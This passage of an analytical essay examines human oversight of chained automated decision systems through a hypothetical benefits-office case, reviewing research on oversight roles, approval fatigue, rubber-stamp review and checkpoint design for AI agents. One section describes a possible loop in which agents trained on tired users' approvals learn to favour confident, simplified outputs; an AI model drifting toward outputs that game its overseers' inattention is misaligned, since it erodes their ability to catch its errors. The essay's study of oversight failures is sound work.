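A colleague of hers has a harder case. His brother sends him €450 for the rent with the message "pay me back when you can". Suppose a gift counts as income under the benefit rules and a loan does not. A language model can set out both readings and estimate which one the brothers had in mind, but they may never have decided. Treating the money as a gift saves the office money, while treating it as a loan lets the claimant keep his benefit. Somebody has to decide which reading will count, so a fuller message wouldn't resolve this.

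Technical repairs also rely on such decisions. Wang and colleagues added a field listing who was allowed to see each fact. When they filled it in correctly, two of their three models disclosed nothing to the wrong audience. When they reversed the entries, disclosures returned to about the level seen with no warning, so the field's effectiveness depended on the judgment of whoever filled it in.

Defining a field also gives somebody power. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, objected to office systems that sorted people's statements into fixed types of intention, because she thought such categories brought an agenda of discipline and control. Winograd's defence of shared structure was a reply to her. They can both be right, because a benefits agency with a million claimants needs a field called "income", and whoever defines it has power over people who had no say in the definition.

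This does not necessarily mean that a person must settle each case. Sileno and colleagues locate meaning outside the program, but they conclude that programs acting under people's directives need enough autonomy to judge whether a requested use is justified. They would keep human experts involved in decisions about discrimination. Weizenbaum's 1967 argument also allows for some judgment by programs, since he thought that no person fully understands another and that a machine's understanding could be adequate for a limited purpose.

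Winograd and Flores's point about commitment holds up better as models improve. When a program classifies the €450 as a loan, the claimant can rely on that classification only if the office will stand by it next year. The office could promise to do so without having a caseworker read each case, but it would still need someone with the authority to decide what "loan" means when a claimant disputes it, and to make all three programs use that meaning.

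## The case for designing oversight across the whole chain

Only someone with authority over the whole chain can make all three programs use the same meaning of "loan". The caseworker who approves letters at the end of the chain doesn't have that authority, and she can't tell from the label "overpayment" that program A left out February. Some lawyers, computer scientists and regulators want organisations to design the arrangement of people and programs as a whole, because a person added to a finished chain can do little about what happened earlier in it.

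Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply this idea to law. The three American law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no position on which decisions a program may make. They object to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, in which a lawmaker who knows that programs handle unusual cases badly adds a person and expects the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used since the 1950s to divide up work. In practice, the person may slow the program down, the program may rush the person, and the handover between them can fail. In August 2017, ten sailors died when the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit another ship after its crew unknowingly transferred the steering from one station to another. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small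 that neither helmsman noticed it.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues say that lawmakers who require a person in the loop rarely specify what that person should do. They list nine possible roles, and one caseworker may fill several of them at once.

| Role | What the caseworker would do in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that February's wages came late and cancel the debt |
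| Resilience | Take over by hand when program C breaks down |
| Justificatory | Explain to the cook why the office wants the money |
| Dignitary | Treat her as a person and let her speak |
| Accountability | Answer for the demand if it is wrong |
| Stand-in | Show that the office has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the chain down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that a program might otherwise take |
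| Interface | Enter what the cook says and tell her the result |

These roles require different powers. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions needs to understand how the programs reached them but doesn't need the power to change them, and one who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all.

The roles can also conflict. Staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to say the office needs them to catch errors, even when better software might catch more. A respectful conversation may matter a great deal to the cook without improving accuracy. The office can't find out whether a checkpoint works until it has decided what the checkpoint is for.

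Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone reviewing the case. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of review. To settle a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but the 44% error rate suggests that this alone would not be enough.

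Regulators of dangerous machinery have long asked for more than a person's presence. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an instrument showed an open valve as closed, American regulators began to require control rooms that reflect current research on how people work with machines. American railway regulators make designers put displays close to the controls they belong to and use no more than seven colours. Designers must also record their assumptions about human performance, so that the company can compare them with experience. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where mistakes don't kill people. But recording assumptions takes little effort, and a benefits office could start by writing down what share of wrong flags it expects a caseworker to catch.

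### Whether the person can do it

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and propose four conditions that must hold for a person to do this.

The person overseeing the decision must have the power to change what happens, called causal power. A broken stop button doesn't give them that power, nor does an approval screen whose answers nobody acts on. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment service could officially override the category that an algorithm gave each job seeker, but the EDPS reports that local managers in some places discouraged or forbade overrides.

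The person must know enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access, and it does not require perfect knowledge. A caseworker who saw both months of wages could have helped the cook without understanding how program A matches surnames.

Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out. A reviewer may lack it when exhausted, or when the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

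The person must also have fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, much as program A does. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices, but many let them through without proper review because management rewarded volume. The EDPS judged that these employees understood enough to stop a wrong notice and in theory had the power to do so, but their targets discouraged them from using it.

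The list overlaps with the knowledge, information, time and authority that make an intervention competent. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as helping a person meet the conditions, and they treat time pressure as undermining those conditions. Motive is the important addition, because a well-trained caseworker with plenty of time may still approve bad demands if her manager pays a bonus for money recovered. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough; they say only that effectiveness comes in degrees and depends on the setting.

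In a chain, one person will rarely meet all four conditions. The caseworker at the end can stop a letter but doesn't see the data for February, while the analyst who maintains program A knows about the filter but has no say over letters. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing oversight among at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single results before they do harm. Those in the systemic layer monitor results in bulk and change the programs, the task or the organisation. Those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The benefits office has people who could fill each layer, but they need a way to reach each other. If the caseworker cancels twelve debts in a week because of late wages and the analyst never hears of it, program A will keep producing more like them.

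### How often the programs consult someone

A capable person may still have little influence if she is brought in only after the programs have finished. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes such differences in human involvement using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. An *oracle machine* is a procedure that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. Calling her an oracle means only that the programmers could not write her answers into the program beforehand, and she can still be wrong.

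Their analysis turns on what they call a *real query*. This is a question where different answers lead to different sets of possible results. If program C asked for the caseworker's opinion and then sent the same letter whatever she said, it would not have made a real query. An order to stop does not count as one either, because it ends the run without a result. Counting real queries gives three kinds of human involvement:

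- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real query. The caseworker sees "overpayment, €450" and can let the letter go or stop it.
- **Endpoint action** involves exactly one, at the very end, and the answer becomes the result. The programs finish their work, and the caseworker chooses whether to demand €450, demand less, offer instalments or write the debt off.
- **Involved interaction** involves more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance, and the programs continue computing between them. Program A asks whether February's missing wages mean that the cook didn't work or that her employer paid late. The answer decides which months program B compares, and program B may then have a question of its own.

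Endpoint action corresponds mathematically to a *many-one reduction*, and involved interaction to a *Turing reduction*. A reduction solves one problem using answers to another. Suppose an oracle can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and a machine must use it to determine whether a program will run forever. If the machine can reverse the oracle's answer, one question is enough. If it must return the answer unchanged, no machine can do the task for every program. So a procedure that can keep working with the answers can solve every problem that a procedure with one final question can solve, and some others.

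Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction makes the best use of a given person, and they want the law to encourage it. They recognize that people differ from mathematical oracles. For example, 20 fixed yes-or-no questions are equivalent in principle to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, although most people could answer the questions and nobody could read the list.

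The classification measures how much influence a person has over the computation, not how well the claimant is protected. A working stop button would have been enough to protect the cook, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping a crucial safety role. The line between the first two kinds also depends on what counts as a result. If the office treats "no demand" as a decision in her favour, the person with the button is choosing between two results, and pressing it becomes an endpoint action.

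Asking the person more questions also has drawbacks. It tires them, and a long exchange can look like serious involvement even if the answers barely affect the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues also describe what they consider an unavoidable trade-off, in which repeated questions leave a better record of how the chain reached its result but make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake.

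### Five places where oversight fails

One of the researchers behind *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022, and several times heard developers say that a problem would be human error and therefore not their concern. The paper divides human error into four categories and adds failures of the program itself.

| Where the failure lies | Example in the benefits office |
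|---|---|
| The program | Program A matches the cook's declaration with another person's tax record |
| The process | Letters go out at five o'clock even if the caseworker hasn't finished |
| The interface | The screen shows a label and an amount but no months |
| The person | After 300 correct labels, the caseworker stops reading |
| Outside circumstances | A ministry demands more recovered money than the office can honestly find |

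The likely failures depend on the arrangement. Someone who can only stop letters may lose concentration, or lack the courage to halt a process her managers want to keep running. When someone makes a single decision at the end, a lot depends on what the screen shows at that moment. When someone is consulted repeatedly, the usual problems are unclear roles and accumulated tiredness.

One accident can combine several failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software misclassified her for about four seconds, and the driver got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was looking down after 19 minutes with nothing to do. That was human error, but retraining the driver would not have fixed the software or the late warning.

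### Where to put a checkpoint

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every step of a long chain, and recommends choosing where to intervene according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three arrangements that developers of AI agents commonly use. The agent may wait for approval before each consequential action, act and then present the result for review, or run by itself until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence.

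A checkpoint can catch only the errors that are visible at that point in the chain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's overall plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of its later steps. In the benefits office, late wages are easier to spot at the earlier link, but a caseworker between programs B and C could more easily see that a claimant has just received two other demands.

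*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes concentrating attention before actions that are hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty, or affect people other than those who delegated them. Every demand for repayment affects someone else, so the last criterion doesn't help the office choose, but reversibility does. The office can withdraw a mistaken letter, but if it deducts money in error, the cook may have needed that money for rent. If caseworkers are scarce, the office could send letters with an easy way to object and require a person's approval before the first deduction. However, some claimants will trust a mistaken letter and pay money they don't owe.

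*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends grading each stage of a task separately, using the grades to decide which stages need a person, and then checking that this person can do the job. In the benefits office, program A could still compare the records, while a person decides whether a mismatch is a debt.

### What should travel with a result

The caseworker can use her position only if the information reaches her. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "decision–action lineage", a record that runs from the source data to the effects of an action and has one entry for every handover between agents. Program A's entry for the cook might read:

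- **Source:** her declaration and the tax record, for March only. Months in which the tax figure is lower are missing.
- **Uncertainty:** 90% that both records belong to the same person. The surnames differ by one letter.
- **Intended use:** to prompt a clerk to compare the two records. A mismatch does not establish a debt.
- **Human review:** none so far.

Program B's makers could have treated the mismatch as a debt only by ignoring the third line, and the first line would have shown a caseworker where to look. The EDPS likewise wants systems to supply confidence scores and a clear rationale. It cautions that simple explanations can make people more likely to trust a wrong result, so the entry should include facts the caseworker can check herself.

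The last line is there because handing a result to a person can make it look verified when nobody has checked it, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns. "Approved by a caseworker" would be misleading in this way if she saw only the amount. "Caseworker checked the amount against the label, did not see wage records" takes a few seconds longer to read, but it shows the next person what remains to check.

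### While a person decides

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review process that pauses the action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and then continues as the reviewer directs. Somebody also has to decide what happens during the pause. Engineers give robots a safe failure mode, such as stopping or returning home. The equivalent for program C is to send nothing and leave the benefit unchanged.

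Pausing a case can also do harm. If the chain were assessing new claims, holding a doubtful one would leave a person without money until somebody reviewed it. The office might instead pay a provisional amount and accept that it won't recover all of it. Whichever default it chooses, a case that nobody has answered after a week should go to a supervisor. If it goes to program C instead, demands will be approved without review whenever staff fall behind.

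Escalation rules are harder to write than they seem. According to the EDPS, an automated welfare system should alert a person when a case doesn't fit its criteria, and hand over control if necessary. One of its examples is a claimant whose declared income conflicts with their income records. In the benefits office, every mismatch that program A reports fits that description, so the rule would send all of them to a caseworker. A narrower rule could pick out mismatches that follow a month without wages. But such rules only cover problems that someone has anticipated, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a program will detect cases it can't handle.

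With *conformal prediction*, the program's uncertainty determines which cases a person sees. As Sterz and colleagues explain, the program gives a set of possible answers instead of one, which its makers design to contain the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the chain continues, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In a large 2025 study by Straitouri and colleagues, which *Autonomous Research Agents* cites, narrowing people's choices to such a set produced better results than either the person or the program achieved alone. For the cook, program B might return both "overpayment" and "wages paid late", but only if its makers had included late wages among the possible answers. The 95% would also hold only for cases similar to those they used for calibration.

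### Reviewing 5,000 flags

Suppose program A raises 5,000 flags in a month and 1,000 of them are wrong. At ten minutes each, a full review takes about 833 hours, or four weeks for six caseworkers who do nothing else. The value of that review depends on how many errors they catch, which only experiments can establish. The office would send out 200 wrongful demands if they caught 80% of the errors and 800 if they caught 20%, though the review would take the same time and the files would carry the same signatures in both cases.

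Reviewers also clear some correct flags by mistake. If they clear 5% of the 4,000 correct flags, the office misses 200 real overpayments.

Checking a random sample takes much less time. Reviewing 200 flags takes about 33 hours and should reveal about 40 errors if the reviewers recognise each one. With random variation, the number would usually fall between 29 and 51, so the office could be confident that the true error rate was far above, say, 5%. It could decide in advance to halt the chain if more than 20 flags in the sample are wrong.

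Reviewing a sample does little for people outside it unless the office acts on the results. About 960 wrong flags remain among the other 4,800. The EDPS calls sampling inherently retrospective because reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect. That is the usual practice, but an office can hold the whole batch until reviewers finish the sample. Halting the batch would then protect all 1,000 wrongly flagged people but delay 4,000 justified demands.

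A third option is to review the flags most likely to be wrong. Suppose 600 flags follow a month without wages, and these include 500 of the 1,000 errors. Reviewing them would take 100 hours, and caseworkers who caught 80% of those errors would prevent 400 wrongful demands.

| Arrangement | Hours of review | Wrongful demands sent |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full review, 80% of errors caught | 833 | 200 |
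| Full review, 20% of errors caught | 833 | 800 |
| Sample of 200, other letters go out | 33 | About 960 |
| Sample of 200, all letters held, chain halted | 33 | None until it restarts |
| Review of the 600 riskiest, 80% of errors caught | 100 | 600 |

The targeted review prevents four wrongful demands an hour, against about one for the better of the two full reviews. It would miss kinds of error nobody had predicted, so the office would still need the random sample to find those. Once a sample had exposed the problem with late wages, changing program A's filter might clear most of the 500 without any caseworker reading them.

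Careless reviewers can also keep the stopping rule from working. If they notice only 20% of the errors in the sample, they will report about eight, too few to stop the chain. The office could give reviewers a full hour for each sampled flag, since that would take 200 hours, less than a quarter of the time for a full review. It could also let them telephone the claimants.

### Training, workload and a person in charge

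The EDPS's 2025 advice on training starts with what the system can and cannot do and which actions reviewers may take. It recommends showing reviewers real failures, because research has found that seeing errors during training can reduce automation bias. Reviewers should also know which kind of mistake is worse in their setting. A bank's fraud team may worry about blocking honest customers, while a clinic that screens for breast cancer worries most about missing cases.

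A caseworker can also record her own view before she sees the program's label. Two people can review the same case, either one after the other or separately, without knowing each other's answers. Separate reviews guard better against the influence of the first opinion. To keep airport security staff alert, software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into their X-ray images and tells them immediately whether they spotted them. The benefits office could likewise plant known errors among the flags to measure how many its caseworkers catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for measurements of this kind, along with the reviewer's time and mental load and how well things recover after an intervention.

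Some safeguards make review worse. Sterz and colleagues think that a duty to explain oneself may make reviewers more attentive, but a caseworker who has to file a report only when she overrides the program may let doubtful results stand. Too many approval requests also lower the quality of review, according to *Agent-Native Applications*. A checkpoint added at one link can therefore weaken the next checkpoint if the same people staff both.

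All this assumes an employer who can train reviewers and limit their workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user of a commercial AI agent is often also its overseer, and has to prevent harm and authorise actions while trying to get something done. A person who books travel through an agent has no colleague to review the same case.

The cook could also have told the office what was wrong. The EDPS wants organisations to build in feedback forms and clear routes of appeal, and to use what people report to find blind spots. For her objection to be used that way, it has to reach the analyst responsible for program A as well as the caseworker who cancels her debt.

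Someone has to be responsible for these connections. Where agents pass work to other agents or across organisations, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping oversight coherent to whoever runs the layer that coordinates them. The benefits office has no such layer, only a data team, a correspondence unit and an outside supplier. Its director would therefore have to put one person in charge of the chain, with the right to halt it and change what passes between the programs. The supplier's contract would need to give that person access to program B's cutoff. Otherwise she could find the fault in Monday's sample but have to wait for the supplier's next update to correct it.

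## The case that human checks give false assurance

Most rules on automated decisions require only that a person take part somewhere in the chain, not that an organisation put one person in charge of all of it. Some critics think this requirement makes people less safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the fullest version of their argument. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines, court rulings and manuals that describe what people should do when governments use algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment about one result when a program produces it, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

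| What the policy asks for | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's federal directive, under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green thinks none of these requirements protects people reliably. An organisation can technically comply with a limit on "solely" automated decisions just by adding a person to the process. Such limits also don't cover many of the tools that have angered the public, because judges and child-welfare staff were already making the final decisions. Many of these laws let people request a human review, but only after the decision has harmed them, and many people never learn that they can request one.

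Green argues that giving the person real discretion helps little if people are bad at judging a program's results. He reads the experiments as showing that people often accept wrong advice and overrule good advice. The seven policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement don't define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the program, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Judges are already free to disagree, and Green cites evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong results and that automation bias persists after training.

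He also sees a mismatch in the reviewer's job. An agency usually adopts a program because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This argument is good when the reviewer and the program have the same information, but weaker when the reviewer knows something the program doesn't, as a caseworker would if she could see the school cook's February wages.

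### How a weak check protects a bad program

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed programs look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about the program's errors and biases, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If the court didn't trust COMPAS to do that, he argues, it should have kept the scores away from judges until the program was better.

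Human oversight also lets an agency praise a program while disclaiming responsibility for its output. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

The blame can then fall on the staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that they investigated badly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

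The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a program less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its faults. It gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would notice mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. The paper advises anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it.

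Part of Green's argument applies even if reviewers are excellent. Correcting wrong facial-recognition matches, for example, doesn't address the objection that police shouldn't scan a city's faces at all. Better review might even make that objection harder to argue, because the system would make fewer visible mistakes.

### Evidence first, then public approval

Green proposes that agencies justify a program in two stages before they use it. He doesn't want them to remove the reviewer and let the program run alone.

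In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the program belongs in the decision. Green rules out some uses however accurate the program is, including police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the program. Trust requires open access to the code and training data, and tests of accuracy and fairness that become stricter as the stakes rise.

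| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy program** | Mainly or only people, with the program used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy program** | Mainly or only the program | Mainly or only people, with the program used where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the program, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency may adopt the program only if these experiments show that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. After adoption, the agency records when staff overrule the program.

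In the second stage, the agency must publish the report and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments that want new surveillance technology must publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. American federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them.

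The proposal moves responsibility to the people who choose the program. A director who has signed a report saying that caseworkers can catch the program's errors will find it harder to blame a caseworker later. But Green asks for experimental proof that reviewers are effective and offers no such proof for public approval. He calls robust public participation an open challenge. A council that approves a long technical report after a short discussion could give a bad program false legitimacy, just as a caseworker's signature can.

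### People who are there only to approve

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term *quasi-automation* for a process that is automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results, and he gives three cases of it.

- **Partly self-driving cars.** A driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies. Wagner thinks the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for an accident.
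- **Border searches.** Programs use passenger records and social media to pick out possible criminals on a flight. Officers may be free to ignore a tip in theory, but their force wants each search carried out because the result, positive or negative, helps to calibrate the program. The officer is personally liable for mistakes and the software's developers are not.
- **Facebook's moderators.** Poorly paid contractors had a few seconds to judge each post that programs passed on to them, and another program checked their answers for consistency.

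The evidence for these cases is uneven. Wagner's claim that officers follow every tip rests partly on conversations with people who know the work. He concedes that Facebook may have needed moderators for tasks that programs couldn't yet do, so giving an impression of human control was at most one of its reasons for using them.

His seven signs of quasi-automation include too little time, training, information or authority, which would also make an intervention incompetent. He also lists poor support for people doing distressing work, and systems that operators have to adapt to when the systems should adapt to them. The most surprising sign is heavy personal liability. An employer that gives someone little control and a lot of legal risk may be employing them mainly to take the blame.

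Wagner also suspects quasi-automation when reviewers rarely disagree with the program. But a reviewer might approve 99% of cases either because the program is excellent or because the reviewer is inattentive. Planting errors among the cases could show which is true. Green considers the opposite case, in which staff often have to overrule the program, and says the agency should then repair it or stop using it.

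Wagner proposes applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems as well. Employers would then gain nothing from a token reviewer and would have a reason to give reviewers more time and training. With a similar aim, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls token review "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing whether reviewers have the practical power to judge independently, including whether they are protected from their own organisation.

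### How overseeing AI agents wears away skill

Even a competent reviewer may lose skill over time. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents have this effect on the people who supervise them.

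An agent may ask for permission many times during one task. To answer properly, the user has to follow its plan, its choice of tools and what it has already done, but the agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it. Users who keep pressing "approve" eventually stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study that Passi co-wrote and that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

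Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. The evidence for this lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for inattention, and some of it is users' own complaints. One study measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from approving an agent's actions. An observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies is more relevant.

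Careless approval may also make the agent worse. Developers often train systems on human feedback and count approvals as successes. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this as a possible feedback loop and don't claim to have measured it.

They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. An agent could ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and present related actions together so the user can see how they relate. At high-stakes moments, it could ask the user, "What evidence would change your mind?"

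Employers can have staff regularly do the work without AI, enforce breaks, rotate people between jobs, and keep anyone who gains from an approval out of the decision to grant it. They can also check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could easily turn it into a performance target that reviewers learn to meet by waiting before they click.

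One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper responds that people evaluate what a search engine gives them, but they have to authorise an agent's actions. Another objection is that better-behaved agents will need less oversight. That may be true, but if agents learn from the approvals of inattentive people, those approvals are poor evidence that the agents behave well.

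### An approver at the end of the chain

Suppose the benefits office hires an approver for the month's 5,000 flags, and she catches only 20% of the 1,000 errors but never rejects a correct flag. She approves 4,800 demands, 800 of them wrong, so the share of wrongful demands falls only from one in five to one in six. But the office now has a record of a person approving 96% of the program's flags, which a director could easily mistake for 96% accuracy.

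If that figure persuades the director to leave program A alone, the approver has made matters worse. Changing program A's filter to remove 400 of the errors caused by late wages would leave 600 wrongful demands, even without an approver. The harm would grow if the supplier retrained program B on her approvals, because they include 800 mistakes marked as correct.

The fraud findings of Michigan's MIDAS system were often wrong even when staff had been involved, which suggests that a late check can leave an upstream fault in place. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) gave reasons for the reversals so far in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wage information. Staff had evidently not corrected this, though the figures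 don't show how much they did or what they could see.

Green writes about single algorithms, but his test is more demanding for a chain. Program A might pass it alone, but the office would still have to test all three programs together on old cases with known outcomes, including cases of late wages. If the office couldn't show that the chain and its reviewers worked, it shouldn't connect the programs. Program A could still send mismatches to a clerk.

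Better results wouldn't justify every chain of programs. The cook's neighbour reported a new job late while her father was dying. Whether to reclaim money from her is a matter of discretion, and Green's table would leave that decision mainly or entirely to people, even if the programs calculated every debt correctly.

### Is a weak check better than none?

One reply is that 800 wrongful demands are better than 1,000. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) supports this with evidence from staff who decided which reports of child abuse to investigate. A fault sometimes made their risk scores wrong, but the staff were free to contradict the scores, which reduced the effect of the errors. Unlike the approver in the benefits office, though, they could also see the correct information in another part of the data system.

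This reply is right if everything else stays the same. An office that already runs a bad chain shouldn't dismiss its approver while it repairs the chain. Green's objection applies when the office launches the chain, or puts off the repair, because it has an approver. To answer him, the office would have to show that it would have made the same choices without her.

Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need the automation. This overlooks that checking a decision can be much quicker than making one, and that staff can concentrate on the riskiest cases. But the argument is a fair warning to any office that promises careful review of every decision and also expects to save most of its staff costs.

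An office can stop having a caseworker approve each letter and still keep one to hear objections. This answers the more serious worry that removing the person leaves no one to complain to. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) describes this arrangement in the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform may automate its first decision to remove a post but must involve qualified staff in handling complaints.

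Appeals help only the people who make them. Michigan eventually reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them (WKAR, 2017). So if several claimants showed that their wages had come late, an office that relies on appeals would have to stop the deductions and reopen every similar case, including those of people who had never complained.

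## The case for programs checking programs within limits people set

If an approver at the end of the chain catches only one error in five, the benefits office could give her job to another program. People would still decide what the programs may do, how much money they may move and when they must stop, but nobody would look at most cases. The argument for this is that evidence should settle whether a program is fit to decide, and that people are bad at supervising programs that usually get things right.

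### Testing whether a program decides well

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, made the first claim in 1979. He thought people could learn how well a computer decides from its record and from the reasons it gives. Under clear standards, the record is usually enough. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, such as those a professor uses to grade essays, the reasons matter more because nobody can just count the correct decisions. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain why. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

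The school cook's case falls under a clear standard, because payslips show whether her wages came late. The office could test a program on thousands of old cases like hers. The standard is fuzzy for deciding whether to show her neighbour leniency over a genuine debt, so the office would have to read the program's reasons in such cases and judge whether they were good.

Weizenbaum objected that a computer remains an outsider to human affairs. Moor replied that this objection confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat an infection better than anyone in the community, and a computer that never falls ill may still choose the right drug.

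Moor also rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. He imagined computers that drive much more safely than people, and an accident rate that rises sharply when people override them. In that case, he argued, it would be better to make overriding impossible. This contradicts the principle that a program should decide only if competent people can intervene, at least for individual manoeuvres. But the people in his example would still control the system, because they could take the cars off the road or change the rules the cars follow.

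He would never let computers decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or which of them come first. He also said people must keep asking how a computer's competence has been demonstrated, and why using it is better than using a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage these questions. A company might announce, for example, that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority.

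### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation", wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Later research on pilots, ships' crews and drivers found that people also become less watchful as a machine becomes more reliable. A program that is nearly always right is therefore the riskiest to supervise. Experts are as prone to this as novices, and a second reviewer may not help, because each reviewer tends to leave the work to the other. Experiments can test whether an automated check does better, such as a 2026 comparison of human and automated approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

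These findings support a strict rule that, in high-stakes decisions, a program should be given a task only if it does it clearly better than a competent person. Supervision can't make up for a program that falls short, because supervisors relax long before the program is good enough. The rule has a narrow exception for tools that draw on information people lack and are so obviously fallible that nobody trusts them too much. A judge might use a statistical estimate of reoffending, for example. The exception shrinks as the tool improves, since judges may start to rely on it before it is good enough.

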